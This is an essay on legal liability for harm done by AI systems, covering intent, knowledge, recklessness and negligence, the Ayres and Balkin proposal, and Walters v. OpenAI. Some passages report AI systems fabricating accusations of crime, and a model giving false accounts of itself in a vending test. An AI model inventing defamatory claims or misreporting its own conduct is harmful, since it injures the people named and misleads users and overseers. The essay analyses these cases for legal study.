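# Can an AI System Have a Guilty Mind? Intent, Knowledge and Recklessness in Liability Law

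## What liability law means by a state of mind

Many legal wrongs have a mental element, or mens rea (Latin for "guilty mind"), which is a state of mind that a prosecutor or claimant must prove to establish liability. A killing may be murder, manslaughter or an accident, and a false statement may be a fraud or an honest mistake, depending on what the person responsible wanted, knew or noticed. Judges and legislators developed these rules for human beings and later extended them to companies. AI systems now write accusations, negotiate contracts and operate other software with little human direction. When one of them does harm, the rules still require a state of mind, but it is unclear whether the system has one, whether anybody behind it does, or whether it matters.

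Suppose a hospital receives an email falsely claiming that a nurse it has just hired stole morphine from her last employer. The hospital dismisses her.

Five different people might have sent that email. The first made up the theft to get the nurse sacked. The second has nothing against her, but took the morphine and needs someone else to take the blame. The third heard the story from a colleague who often invents things, thought it might well be untrue, and passed it on anyway. The fourth mixed up two nurses with the same surname and never thought to check. The fifth checked but relied on a forged pharmacy record.

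The nurse loses the same job in every version, but her legal position differs. In most American states, a private person who sues for defamation must show at least that the defendant was careless about the truth. She would probably win against the first four senders and lose against the fifth. If she were a public official, she would have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the sender knew the accusation was false or was reckless about whether it was true, so she would also lose against the fourth. A criminal statute against *knowingly* making false accusations would apply only to the first two.

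American lawyers describe these differences using terms from the Model Penal Code, a template for state legislatures that the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and academics, published in 1962. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the drafters wanted legislatures to replace older words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, with four defined terms. Section 2.02 of the Code ranks these terms from purpose down to negligence (UMKC School of Law, *Model Penal Code*).

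A person acts with purpose towards a result when causing it is their "conscious object", which describes the first sender. Knowledge requires awareness that the result is practically certain to follow, whether or not the person wants it. The second sender takes no pleasure in the dismissal but knows that no hospital will keep a nurse it believes to be stealing drugs. Recklessness means that someone "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave; the third sender did that. Negligence covers the fourth. It applies to someone who was unaware of such a risk and should have been aware of it, where the failure to notice is itself a gross departure from reasonable care. (Civil courts set a lower bar and ask only for a lack of reasonable care.)

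The top two grades, purpose and knowledge, are easy to confuse. Justice Elena Kagan used examples of drivers to distinguish them in *Borden v. United States* (2021), a U.S. Supreme Court sentencing case about reckless assault. A driver who steers straight at a neighbour he hates, wanting to hit him, acts with purpose. A getaway driver who sees a pedestrian ahead and drives on, knowing the car will run the man over, acts with knowledge, even though he would much prefer a clear road. In a passage that Courthouse News quotes, a third driver is merely reckless because he consciously runs the risk of injuring a child, and does so, without being practically certain that he will.

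Two of the Code's rules are important when the sender is a machine. First, the Code applies its grades to each element of an offence separately, so a sender can purposely seek the dismissal while being only reckless about whether the accusation is true. Second, where a statute does not mention a mental element, the Code requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness, and negligence is not enough. An offence therefore ordinarily requires awareness of a risk, but not a plan.

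"Intention" means only purpose in the Code, but in tort, the law of civil wrongs, it also covers results that the defendant knew were substantially certain. *The Phantom Agent*, an article by Gervais and Nay on AI and legal responsibility, cites *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955) for this broader meaning. In that case, a five-year-old moved a chair as a woman was about to sit on it. He could be liable for an intentional wrong if he knew that she was about to sit down, even if he meant her no harm.

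Purpose, knowledge and recklessness are subjective standards: they turn on what this particular defendant wanted, knew or noticed. Negligence is an objective standard, which measures conduct against that of a reasonable person, and a defendant who sincerely saw no danger can still fall short of it. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, illustrates it with *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). A man built a haystack at the edge of his land, heard repeated warnings from his neighbour that it could catch fire, and said he would chance it. It burned, and so did the neighbour's cottages. His lawyers argued that he had followed his own best judgement, and the judges refused to measure care by anything so variable. (On those facts a modern prosecutor might well call him reckless.)

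The choice of standard can decide a case. Colorado convicted Billy Counterman over messages he had sent to a musician, using a test based on how a reasonable person would read them. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that this test was not enough and that the state had to prove recklessness. For threats, this means that the speaker was aware that others could take the words as threatening violence, according to the summary in UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*. The justices chose recklessness after comparing threats with other kinds of unprotected speech, including defamation, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2023) notes.

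Strict liability requires no particular state of mind, so even the fifth sender is liable. Criminal codes use it sparingly. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* requires one of the four grades for every felony and misdemeanour, but none for a lesser offence called a "violation". English defamation law was once much harsher. In *Hulton v. Jones* (1910), a newspaper had invented a disreputable churchwarden called Artemus Jones. A real barrister of that name sued and won, although the newspaper said it had never heard of him.

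### Inferring a state of mind, and attributing one

Because nobody can inspect the sender's mind, lawyers prove a state of mind with direct evidence if they have it, such as a confession, and otherwise with circumstantial evidence, such as drafts of the email, a search history, a quarrel the week before, or a second accusation made after the hospital had replied that it found nothing. Courts can also treat wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding learning the truth, as knowledge. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for practising lawyers, uses *People v. Knoller* to show how awareness is proved. In that California case, two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of an apartment building, and the state's highest court required proof that the owner had been aware of endangering life. Prosecutors could point to about thirty earlier incidents, repeated advice to muzzle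 the dogs, and the owner's admission that she was not strong enough to control them.

Gervais and Nay conclude from this practice that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility and has never been a simple report on inner mental states. Courts, they argue, infer intent, impute it and sometimes make it up. Contract law supports this view. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court made him sell because the buyer could reasonably take him at his word. The judges ascribed an intention to him regardless of whether he had it.

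Criminal law supports them less well. A juror who infers knowledge from a search history is treating the history as evidence of a fact, and the defendant can respond with evidence that he did not know. Under the Code, a mistake is a defence whenever it rules out the purpose, knowledge or recklessness that the offence requires. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, by contrast, no evidence about the seller's private thoughts could have helped him. So a program's behaving as if it had a purpose may be enough for a court under an objective rule, but may leave open whether it actually had that purpose under a subjective one.

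Courts also attribute one actor's conduct and knowledge to another. If an employee of a background-checking firm sends the false email in the course of the job, the firm is liable, however careful its directors were. Lawyers call this doctrine respondeat superior. Companies can commit crimes in a similar way, because courts impute to them what an employee did and knew, and sometimes combine what several employees knew. But a court can attribute knowledge to the firm only if somebody there knew that the accusation was false. If the firm replaces the employee with a program, a court can still fairly easily treat sending the email as the firm's act, but there may be no person whose knowledge it can attribute to the firm.

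### How a language model produces the email

The program is usually a language model, which continues text. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) describes the two main stages of its training. Developers first run an enormous body of human writing through a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and keep adjusting those numbers so that the network gives a higher probability to the word, or fragment of a word, that came next. Then they fine-tune it on conversations, ratings and tasks until it answers questions and follows instructions consistently. To write, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of the text so far. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The randomness is one reason the same request can produce different answers. An AI agent runs the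 model in a loop, in which some of the text consists of commands, other software carries them out, and the results are added to the text. Suppose a recruiter asks such an agent to look into the nurse, and it finds little about her. The model may still produce a false sentence about stolen morphine, because reports of this kind often contain such sentences and the model computes false text in the same way as true text. If the agent has access to email, it can send that sentence.

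Shevlin thinks that the fact that a system only predicts the next word does not settle whether it can intend or know anything. Almost any complex system can be described at several levels, and describing human beings in terms of firing neurons does not show that they have no beliefs. The training process does, however, make a model's statements about itself less reliable as evidence. When a person says they meant to do something, that is good evidence that they meant to do it. A model has learned from text in which people constantly talk about their intentions, so it would produce such statements whether or not it had any intentions. Shevlin recalls a test in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending business in its offices. Claude claimed to have visited an address in person, and announced that it would deliver goods in a blue blazer and a red tie. A court should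 not accept a confession from a model that makes such false claims about itself.

### Four positions a lawyer might borrow

Philosophers have argued for decades about what it takes to have a belief or an intention, and several of their answers appear in legal writing about AI. They use *intentionality* to mean the property these states share of being about something, as a belief may be about the weather. An intention in the everyday sense is only one kind of state with this property.

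Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, regardless of what the system is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple account of pain as a state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for the state to end, and wincing. Neurons play that role in humans, and silicon might play it in other systems. To count as pain, a state must have the right relations to other mental states as well as to behaviour, since a skilled actor can wince without being in pain.

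On this view, an intention to get the nurse dismissed would be an internal state that combines with information about hospitals to produce steps towards her dismissal, and new steps when the first ones fail. Knowledge that the accusation is false would be a state that evidence produces and that then affects what the system does in many tasks. Awareness of risk would be a state that tracks the chance of error and makes the system less likely to press send. A program could have one of these states without the others, and finding out which it has requires empirical work, including examining its internal workings. Whether it has them also depends largely on how closely their role must match the human one. Shevlin cites a theory on which contrary evidence has to make a believer feel bad, and a language model would almost certainly not meet that requirement. Gervais and Nay require far less. They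 use "functional intentionality" to mean pursuing an objective across changing conditions and adjusting when obstacles arise. A functional intention in this sense is a stable disposition to act towards a goal, and having one does not imply consciousness.

Daniel Dennett's approach, first set out in *Intentional Systems* (1971), starts from prediction. People can predict what a thing will do from its physics or, as with alarm clocks, from its design. They can also take what Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls the intentional stance: they treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and expect it to act accordingly. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively really has beliefs. A chess computer meets this test, but a lectern does not, because saying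 that it wants to stay where it is predicts nothing that the speaker did not already know. Dennett even attributes a handful of very thin beliefs to a thermostat, and argues that a system's beliefs grow richer as it acquires more ways of sensing the world and acting on it.

Intention is easy to attribute on this test. Someone who assumes that an agent is pursuing a certain result, and so expects it to try a second route when the first is closed, will often be right. For knowledge, Dennett's rule of thumb is to credit a system with the relevant truths that its experience has made available. He notes that people don't believe someone who watched a gun being loaded and then says "I didn't know the gun was loaded." Jurors reason in the same way. By this rule, an agent that has just opened a file clearing the nurse knows that the accusation is false. A chatbot that denies the theft when a user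 asks one way and affirms it when the user asks another way is a harder case. Dennett accepts that where behaviour is too inconsistent, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs a system has. The test for awareness of risk would be whether one can predict that the system will take more care as the stakes rise.

The drawback for a lawyer is that these states are so easy to attribute. If an AI agent has an intention by this test, so does a chess program, and nobody wants to blame a chess program. Shevlin replies that the program's "beliefs" are only about chess, whereas a language model's cover almost everything that people write about. That difference may justify saying that a language model has beliefs, but it is not a reason to blame the model, and Dennett was not writing about blame.

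John Searle denied that programs have any such states. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a locked room, following English rules for matching Chinese symbols and handing out answers that nobody could tell from a native speaker's. The man understands none of the Chinese, and Searle concluded that a computer running the same rules wouldn't either. Some critics replied that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and paper. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and he would still understand no Chinese. Searle held that whatever meaning a computer's symbols appear to have lies "solely in the minds of those who program them" and those who use them.

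On this view, the program has no intention, no knowledge and no awareness of risk. The view appeals to lawyers because it directs attention to people, but those people may not have the state of mind that a rule requires. The email counts as an accusation of theft because its readers understand English, but the developer and the recruiter who asked for a background check may not have meant to accuse the nurse of anything. Gervais and Nay object that the law has never required intent to be original, and that corporate intent is openly derivative. They are right, though a company usually derives its intent from an employee who had it.

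A last group of philosophers ties mental states to conscious experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* describes a theory on which every state that is about something is either conscious or importantly related to conscious states. Kriegel, in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, reports that few philosophers think intentionality (being about something) depends on consciousness, and names Searle and Colin McGinn as two who have argued that it does. If they are right, a program without experience has no purposes, no knowledge and no awareness of risk. There is no agreed test for whether a program has experience. Shevlin sets the issue aside, as psychologists do when they talk of unconscious motives and biases. The Code's wording gives the minority view some support, since it refers to a "conscious object" and to a person who "consciously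 disregards" a risk. But its drafters were separating people who notice a danger from people who don't, and had no reason to ask whether noticing requires experience.

Unless that last view or Searle's is right, the answer can differ between grades of fault. Shevlin calls belief, desire and intention "shallow" states, because people ascribe them from stable patterns of behaviour and care little about the mechanism, and contrasts them with "deep" states such as pain or nausea, which belong to particular kinds of bodies. Purpose and knowledge look fairly shallow. Awareness of risk is harder to classify, because conscious disregard suggests that the person thought of the danger and went ahead anyway. An agent that persistently tries to get the nurse out of her post might have a functional intention but no internal state that tracks whether its accusations are true. A program that only answers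 questions might hold accurate information about her but pursue no goal. Both might lack awareness that an error could lead to someone losing a job, and the Code requires that awareness of risk when a statute does not specify a state of mind.

A program would need legal personhood, and arguably a body, before it could be convicted, because the Code defines a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association, and an "act" as a bodily movement. The program's state of mind could still affect the liability of the firm that runs it, since courts already impute an employee's knowledge to the employer. If a court were willing to say that the firm's AI agent knew the accusation was false, it could try imputing that knowledge to the firm in the same way. Otherwise, it would have to find the knowledge in a human being or rely on a rule that does not require it.

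## Ayres and Balkin's proposal to stop asking what the program intended

Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), recommend rules that do not require the program to have knowledge or intentions, in order to close a loophole. In criminal, copyright and free speech law, liability or the amount of damages can depend on what someone intended or knew. They think current AI programs do not have intentions the way humans do. A firm that gives a job to a program might therefore escape liability that it would have faced if an employee had done the same thing.

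To close the loophole, Ayres and Balkin treat a program as a technology that some people use and that affects other people. They regard the people and companies who design, deploy and use it as the real parties to any dispute. A court has to decide which of them should bear the cost of the harm, and under what conditions.

The phrase "risky agents" comes from agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. The person they act for can be liable in several ways, which Ayres and Balkin use as models for AI. A background-checking firm is liable for the emails its staff send at work, so it should also be liable for the emails its program sends. An employer is liable for training or supervising staff carelessly, and a developer should likewise be liable for training a model carelessly. They add that a company hosting a program for others to use must make it reasonably safe if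 a reasonable person would know that it could cause harm. These rules rest on the principle that, in general, nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

Ayres and Balkin propose two legal techniques that courts already apply to people and companies. Where necessary, a court should presume that the program intends "the reasonable and foreseeable consequences" of its actions. Where the rule for a human defendant would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the court should ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program acted reasonably. Rules that are already at least as strict as negligence stay as they are. A company whose program acts as a fiduciary (someone who must put the client's interests first) still owes its clients the highest standard of care.

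Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether a language model acted with actual malice in a defamation case. A footnote cites *Walters v. OpenAI*, then a pending suit over a false output. They also reject the comparison with a careless journalist, because we expect journalists to investigate their sources before publishing and language models do not work that way. They instead compare the model to a product with a defective design. Its developer would have to choose training material carefully, build filters against defamatory output, test the system, keep it up to date and warn users, though a warning would not excuse a bad design.

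The recruiter who asked about the nurse would still be subject to ordinary defamation law, with some adjustments. Anyone who writes a prompt to obtain defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it is true, would count as acting with actual malice. Because a reasonable person knows that models generate false claims, a user who passes on an accusation without taking reasonable steps to check it would be careless. Ayres and Balkin allow that this could change if false outputs become rare enough for people to rely on the results.

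Ayres and Balkin treat copyright similarly. A company that took reasonable steps to stop its model from reproducing protected works, such as filtering out near-copies of its training data, could rely on fair use, the American defence for some unlicensed copying. Courts would examine the company's precautions instead of comparing each output with each original.

### Why people get the benefit of a subjective standard

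Ayres and Balkin would judge the people behind a program by a standard of reasonableness. They argue that courts sometimes require more than this because subjective standards protect human liberty, and they rely on *Counterman v. Colorado*, the case about messages to a musician.

The U.S. Supreme Court handled that case in two steps. Whether a message is a threat depends on what it conveys to the person who receives it, so the sender's thoughts are irrelevant at that stage. The justices then added a mental element to protect other speakers. Justice Kagan explained that such people might worry that they could misjudge whether their words count as a threat, that a court could get it wrong, or that they could win and still have to pay for lawyers. Some of them would keep quiet even though what they wanted to say was lawful, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Kagan accepted that requiring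 proof of a mental state would shield some real threats, and the majority chose recklessness, rather than purpose or knowledge, so that fewer would be shielded.

The mental element therefore acts as a buffer around lawful speech, and its width should depend on how many people would otherwise stay silent. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not all of the reasoning, thought the risk of chilling speech was much smaller when a defendant had made repeated unwanted contact, as Counterman had. Justice Barrett dissented and would have kept the objective test, reasoning that neither the social value of a threat nor the injury it causes depends on the speaker's state of mind.

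Ayres and Balkin conclude that a program needs no buffer. Today's programs exercise neither individual autonomy nor political liberty, and fear of being sued does not make them censor themselves. Because there is no speaker to protect, Ayres and Balkin see nothing to outweigh the harm to people like the nurse.

This explanation fits speech better than the rest of criminal law. The law requires intent for theft mainly because it is unfair to punish someone who took the wrong coat by mistake, and it would be unfair even if the risk of punishment deterred nobody from picking up a coat. That concern about fairness has no obvious application to a program, which a court cannot imprison, but it does apply to the engineer who built the program if the engineer is on trial.

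### Nothing to find, nothing to prove, or nothing that matters

"Looking for the program's state of mind is fruitless" can mean that no such state exists, that one may exist but nobody could prove it in court, or that liability need not depend on it even if somebody could prove it exists. People who argue about AI and intent often switch between these claims, although the evidence for each is quite different.

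Whether programs have intentions depends on what counts as an intention. Searle would say that no computer program has them. Ayres and Balkin accept that programs do not have intentions "in the way that humans do". *How to Count AIs* (2026), however, describes AI agents as goal-oriented in a purely behaviourist sense. This is close to what Gervais and Nay call functional intention, and researchers can look for it in experiments.

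Whether anyone could prove a program's intention depends partly on how engineers built it. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes an older style of program that stored its beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly, so an investigator could read them. Systems that learn from data contain no such record, so an investigator has to infer their goals from their behaviour or internal workings.

Ayres and Balkin claim in their title that AI agents lack intentions, but they limit the claim to the programs "we currently have". They need it, at most, to show that the law has a loophole, and much the same loophole would exist if programs had intentions that nobody could prove. Their remedy rests on the claim that liability need not depend on the program's state of mind. If researchers showed that the agent had a functional intention to get the nurse dismissed, the agent still would not be deterred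 by the threat of a lawsuit, the nurse would still be out of work, and the developer could still have prevented the email at a certain cost. The case for judging the developer's precautions would be as good as before, so the argument depends less on the absence of intentions than the title suggests.

The proposal would be harder to defend if the program's state of mind ought to change what people owe. *Towards Responsible AI* suggests that it should, with a manufacturer facing a stricter standard if its agent did harm intentionally than if the harm was negligent or accidental. Ayres and Balkin could accommodate much of this. An agent that keeps pursuing a harmful goal when someone blocks its path is more dangerous than one that blunders, so a reasonable developer would take more care with it. The agent's intention would then be a fact about the risk, like a dog's temper, and the owner would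 still be held to an objective standard.

### A hypothetical filter

The numbers in this example are invented. A company runs a chatbot that employers use for background checks. Every year the chatbot produces 500 false accusations of crime, which cause an average of $10,000 in harm each. A filter costing $2 million a year would stop 400 of them.

The filter would cost $2 million and prevent 400 harms of $10,000 each, or $4 million in total, so leaving it out is unreasonable. Experts might disagree about whether the chatbot internally represented the accusation against the nurse as false, but their testimony would not change the filter's cost or the amount of harm it would prevent.

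Comparing costs with benefits in this way is a standard method of deciding how careful someone should have been. *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* (2012) argues that theorists who reject the method have offered no real alternative for judging acts that are useful but risky. Ayres and Balkin refer to the "risk-utility test", the version courts use to decide whether a product's design is defective.

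The same calculation limits what the company owes. A second filter that stopped the remaining 100 accusations would cost another $2 million and prevent only $1 million of harm, so the company could reasonably do without it. Under a negligence rule, the 100 people the chatbot still accuses would recover nothing, although each has lost as much as the others. Strict liability would compensate them. Ayres and Balkin include strict liability among the objective standards a court might use, but for defamation they choose negligence.

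The example is also easy because it supplies the figures. A real claimant would have to find out how many false accusations the chatbot makes and how many a filter would stop, and the company probably holds most of that information. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that most judges and juries lack the expertise to assess whether an AI system's outputs are reasonable. It proposes that courts look at how the developer built the system, especially whether an agent must ask for confirmation at important points, such as before publishing a factual claim. Jurors would not need to know anything about neural networks to decide whether the recruiter had a chance to read the email before it went out.

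### Who would be chilled

A program may be unable to worry about lawsuits, but its developer can have all the worries Kagan described. A mayor who sues a newspaper over a false accusation must currently prove actual malice, but under the proposal, a developer whose chatbot produces the same sentence would be liable for carelessness. The developer might respond by blocking almost anything unflattering about officials, and readers would lose true statements along with false ones. Ayres and Balkin insist that people and companies are the real parties, so it is odd for them to dismiss this concern on the ground that a program cannot be chilled from speaking.

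Ayres and Balkin do consider listeners, who have their own First Amendment right to receive information. They argue that the standard of protection is generally the same whether one starts from the speaker or the listener, and that a court would not excuse a malicious lie about a public figure because an audience wanted to hear it. That is true, but it does not justify a negligence standard. If the standard is the same, a reader could argue that the actual malice rule should also protect a chatbot's statements about a mayor.

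A better reply is that the cost of a precaution includes the true speech it suppresses. Suppose the $2 million filter also blocked 30,000 accurate answers a year, each worth $100 to the person who asked. It would then cost $5 million and prevent $4 million of harm, so the company could reasonably leave it out. But someone has to put a price on an accurate answer about a politician, and Kagan's reasons for requiring a mental state included the fear that the legal system would err.

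How much this matters depends on who is suing. The nurse can already sue for negligence in most states, so the proposal would add little to what a developer owes her, but a public official would gain a claim that current law withholds by design. The change would be much harder to defend in criminal cases. If prosecutors could convict an engineer of *knowingly* making false accusations by showing that a filter was worth its price, an engineer who did not know about the accusations could go to prison for a bad estimate. Ayres and Balkin discuss only civil claims in detail, and their argument is most convincing there.

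### An employer without an employee

The comparison with employers has a different weakness. Under respondeat superior, an employer usually pays because an employee has committed a wrong. A program has no legal duties to breach, so it is unclear what wrong the firm would be paying for. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) adds that the doctrine presupposes an employment relationship and a right to control the employee. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, make a similar point about corporate crime, where courts still need a culpable human whose intent they can impute to the company.

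Agency law also relies on agents having something to lose. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) quotes an argument by O'Keefe and colleagues that judges developed agency law on the assumption that agents must obey the law themselves and answer for breaking it. Riedl and Desai observe in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) that software, unlike human agents, does not face financial or criminal penalties. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), Desai and Riedl advise against applying agency law to software directly. They would use it as a list of harms to prevent, largely through technical controls.

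Ayres and Balkin's proposal does not require the program itself to have done wrong. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) distinguishes vicarious liability, under which one party is liable for another's conduct, from negligent hiring and negligent supervision, under which an employer is liable for its own. A firm that lets an untested program email accusations to hospitals has itself been careless. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that monitoring will work well on agents that act very quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret. Even the difficulty of monitoring need not excuse the firm, because Ayres and Balkin want courts to consider the choice to use AI at all.

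But this reply leaves the nurse worse off. If a human employee carelessly sends the false email, she can recover from the firm even when its directors did everything right. If a program sends it and she has to rely on negligent supervision, she must prove that somebody at the firm was careless. Replacing the employee with a program then reduces what the firm owes her, which violates the parity principle. Ayres and Balkin could restore parity by judging the email as though an employee had written it, but they rejected that approach when they refused to compare a language model to a journalist.

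*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes a possible compromise, a test by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis. An AI system would count as reasonable at a task if it caused less harm than the weighted average for all humans and AI systems that perform it. A court could apply this test without looking inside the program or finding a careless employee. But a nurse accused by an unusually accurate program would still lose the case, because the program would count as reasonable.

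### Keeping the word "intended"

Ascribed intention is the weaker half of the proposal. If a court must presume that a program intends every foreseeable consequence of what it does, "intended" means "foreseeable", and foreseeability is already a familiar part of negligence. Ayres and Balkin cite a narrower rule in support, the tort rule about substantially certain results in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. That rule requires a claimant to prove that the actor *knew* what would follow. In a shorter version of the argument for a University of Oxford law blog, Ayres and Balkin presume that actors intend the foreseeable consequences "given the state of their knowledge". This presumption again depends on a mental state, and they do not explain how a court should decide what a program knows.

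The label can also be expensive. In copyright, a finding of wilful infringement raises the maximum statutory damages to $150,000 per work. The hypothetical company could foresee 100 false accusations a year even after installing the filter. If a court presumed intent behind each one, it would treat a company that had taken every reasonable precaution as a deliberate wrongdoer.

One defence of the fiction is that courts use similar ones without much harm, as they did with the reluctant farm seller in *Lucy v. Zehmer*. It might also be a useful stopgap until legislators amend a statute that contains the word "intentionally". But Ayres and Balkin never ascribe an intention to a program in their own discussions of defamation and copyright. They ask whether the companies took reasonable care, so they could abandon the presumption without losing much.

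### Tracing intention back to people

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, also focuses on people but keeps intention central. Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, who has given expert testimony in litigation over social media and AI, argues that every machine learning system starts with a human choice about what it should optimise. People then select the training data, decide where and how to deploy the system, write prompts, and monitor what it does. A court can examine each stage, identify who made the decisions, and divide responsibility according to how specific their intentions were and what harm they could foresee.

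Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The maker of a die with only one possible result knows what it will show, while the maker of an ordinary die chooses the odds but not the roll, and may be reckless or negligent about a harmful result without intending it. A developer likewise shapes the probabilities of a model's outputs without choosing the sentence about the nurse. Hilbert holds that only a system that could replace its own objectives with ones owing nothing to any human would break the chain between humans and its outputs, and that no such system exists.

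The chain of intentions leads to a person, but it doesn't show that this person had the state of mind a rule requires. Someone certainly intended the model to predict text well, but that doesn't mean they intended to accuse a nurse of theft or knew the accusation was false. Hilbert instead asks whether the developer could foresee this *category* of harm and could have chosen a safer design. These are objective questions, which bring Hilbert close to Ayres and Balkin. Hilbert offers more help with proof by suggesting that, when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, courts could presume a defect and leave the company to show that it had taken adequate care.

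*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that where many AI agents work together, there may be no unique point at which the chain of responsibility ends, and courts may have to settle for a reasonable compromise among several parties. It also warns of the temptation to look for a human scapegoat. Mukherjee and Chang give the example of a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving test car. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company and charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. A rule requiring courts to look for the people behind the machine therefore also has to specify which people, or the blame may fall on the person physically closest to it.

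Dickinson thinks courts already have most of the rules they need. Defamation law has never required the defendant to have composed the words. Dickinson cites a 1983 Georgia appeals court case as an example of liability for a misprint, in which a telephone directory had printed a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". Drawing on the work of the law professor Eugene Volokh, Dickinson would hold a developer liable if a defective design produced the false statement. For accidents in which nobody can identify a fault, Dickinson lists several existing options, including leaving the loss to private insurance and imposing strict liability.

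Unlike Ayres and Balkin, Dickinson would not lower the mental element to accommodate AI. Even a developer with a well-designed model can be liable if it learns of a defamatory statement, has a chance to correct it and keeps publishing it. The nurse could therefore write to tell the company that the morphine story is false. If the chatbot is still repeating the story a month later, her lawyer can ask who read the letter, to help show that the company knew.

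## Walters v. OpenAI: can a chatbot know that a statement is false?

*Walters v. OpenAI* gave a court the chance to apply the rules of fault to a chatbot. Techdirt's *OpenAI Sued For Defamation Over ChatGPT ‘Hallucination’* (2023) recounts that in May 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl was using OpenAI's ChatGPT to research a federal lawsuit in Washington State. The suit involved the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group on whose board Riehl sat. He gave ChatGPT a link to the complaint and asked what it said. ChatGPT replied that it could not open the link. After further requests it produced a summary anyway, which included a made-up claim that the foundation's founder was accusing Mark Walters of embezzling its money. Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, was one of the foundation's media spokespeople.

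Riehl took about an hour and a half to establish that it was false, according to the ABA Journal, and he never published it. Walters still sued OpenAI in Gwinnett County, Georgia. Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, but on 19 May 2025 she gave summary judgment for OpenAI, meaning she saw nothing in the evidence for a jury to decide.

In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court required public officials suing for defamation to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The Court later extended the rule to public figures. These claimants do not have to show spite, but their proof must be "clear and convincing", which is more than civil courts usually demand. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), private claimants who can prove actual injury need to show only negligence,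 even when the statement is about a matter of public concern, as the Harvard tort scholar John Goldberg explains in a review for Jotwell.

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) described Walters as a nationally known public figure. Cason agreed that he was a public figure. By his own account, his programme reached 1.2 million people in each quarter-hour. She also held that he would have lost even under the negligence rule.

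### Why Walters lost

Cason gave three reasons, each enough to end the case. Goldman quotes her order at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

One reason was that a statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it to be stating facts. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have believed ChatGPT's summary without checking it. Riehl had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT made mistakes, knew from experience that it sometimes gave "flat-out fictional responses", and knew that the lawsuit was more recent than the model's training data. *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a case summary from the law firm Loeb & Loeb, also notes Riehl's admission that he had not believed what ChatGPT told him.

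Walters's claim also failed on damages. He conceded in his deposition that he had lost nothing, and he could not claim punitive damages because he had never made the necessary request for a retraction.

The remaining reason was that Walters had not shown fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent because it had released ChatGPT knowing that it would produce false statements. Cason answered that this would be strict liability, since a developer would have to pay for every error however hard it had tried to avoid errors. To prove negligence, Walters had to show what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have followed and that OpenAI had fallen short of them, but he had no evidence of either. An expert for OpenAI testified that the company had gone to "great lengths" to reduce false outputs, and Walters did not call anyone to rebut this.

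He made a similar argument on actual malice, that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could make things up. Cason replied that Walters had no evidence that "anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that the output Riehl received would probably be false, a reply that a Delaware judge later quoted in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026).

So somebody at OpenAI had to have reason to think that this particular statement was false. Knowing that the system makes mistakes was not enough. Suppose that one in every 200 statements a chatbot makes about named people is false. Its developer can be practically certain that it will make a false statement about somebody this week, but any given statement is still very likely to be true, and nobody at the company has read it. Similarly, newspaper editors know that they will eventually print a serious error, but this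 does not make them reckless about every article.

The comparison favors the developer, though. An editor reads an article before publication and may come to doubt it, but no OpenAI employee reads ChatGPT's answers before its users do, so nobody has a chance to doubt them. If actual malice requires doubts about a particular statement, a company that publishes millions of statements unread will almost never meet that standard. This is close to the loophole that worried Ayres and Balkin.

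Goldman thinks the claim was so weak that other courts can learn little from the case. He also sees a problem with measuring OpenAI against the rest of its industry, because a company of that size largely sets the industry's standards and will probably always meet them.

### Whose knowledge counts

Cason decided fault based on what OpenAI did and what its people could have known. The ruling contains no finding on whether ChatGPT itself knew the accusation was false.

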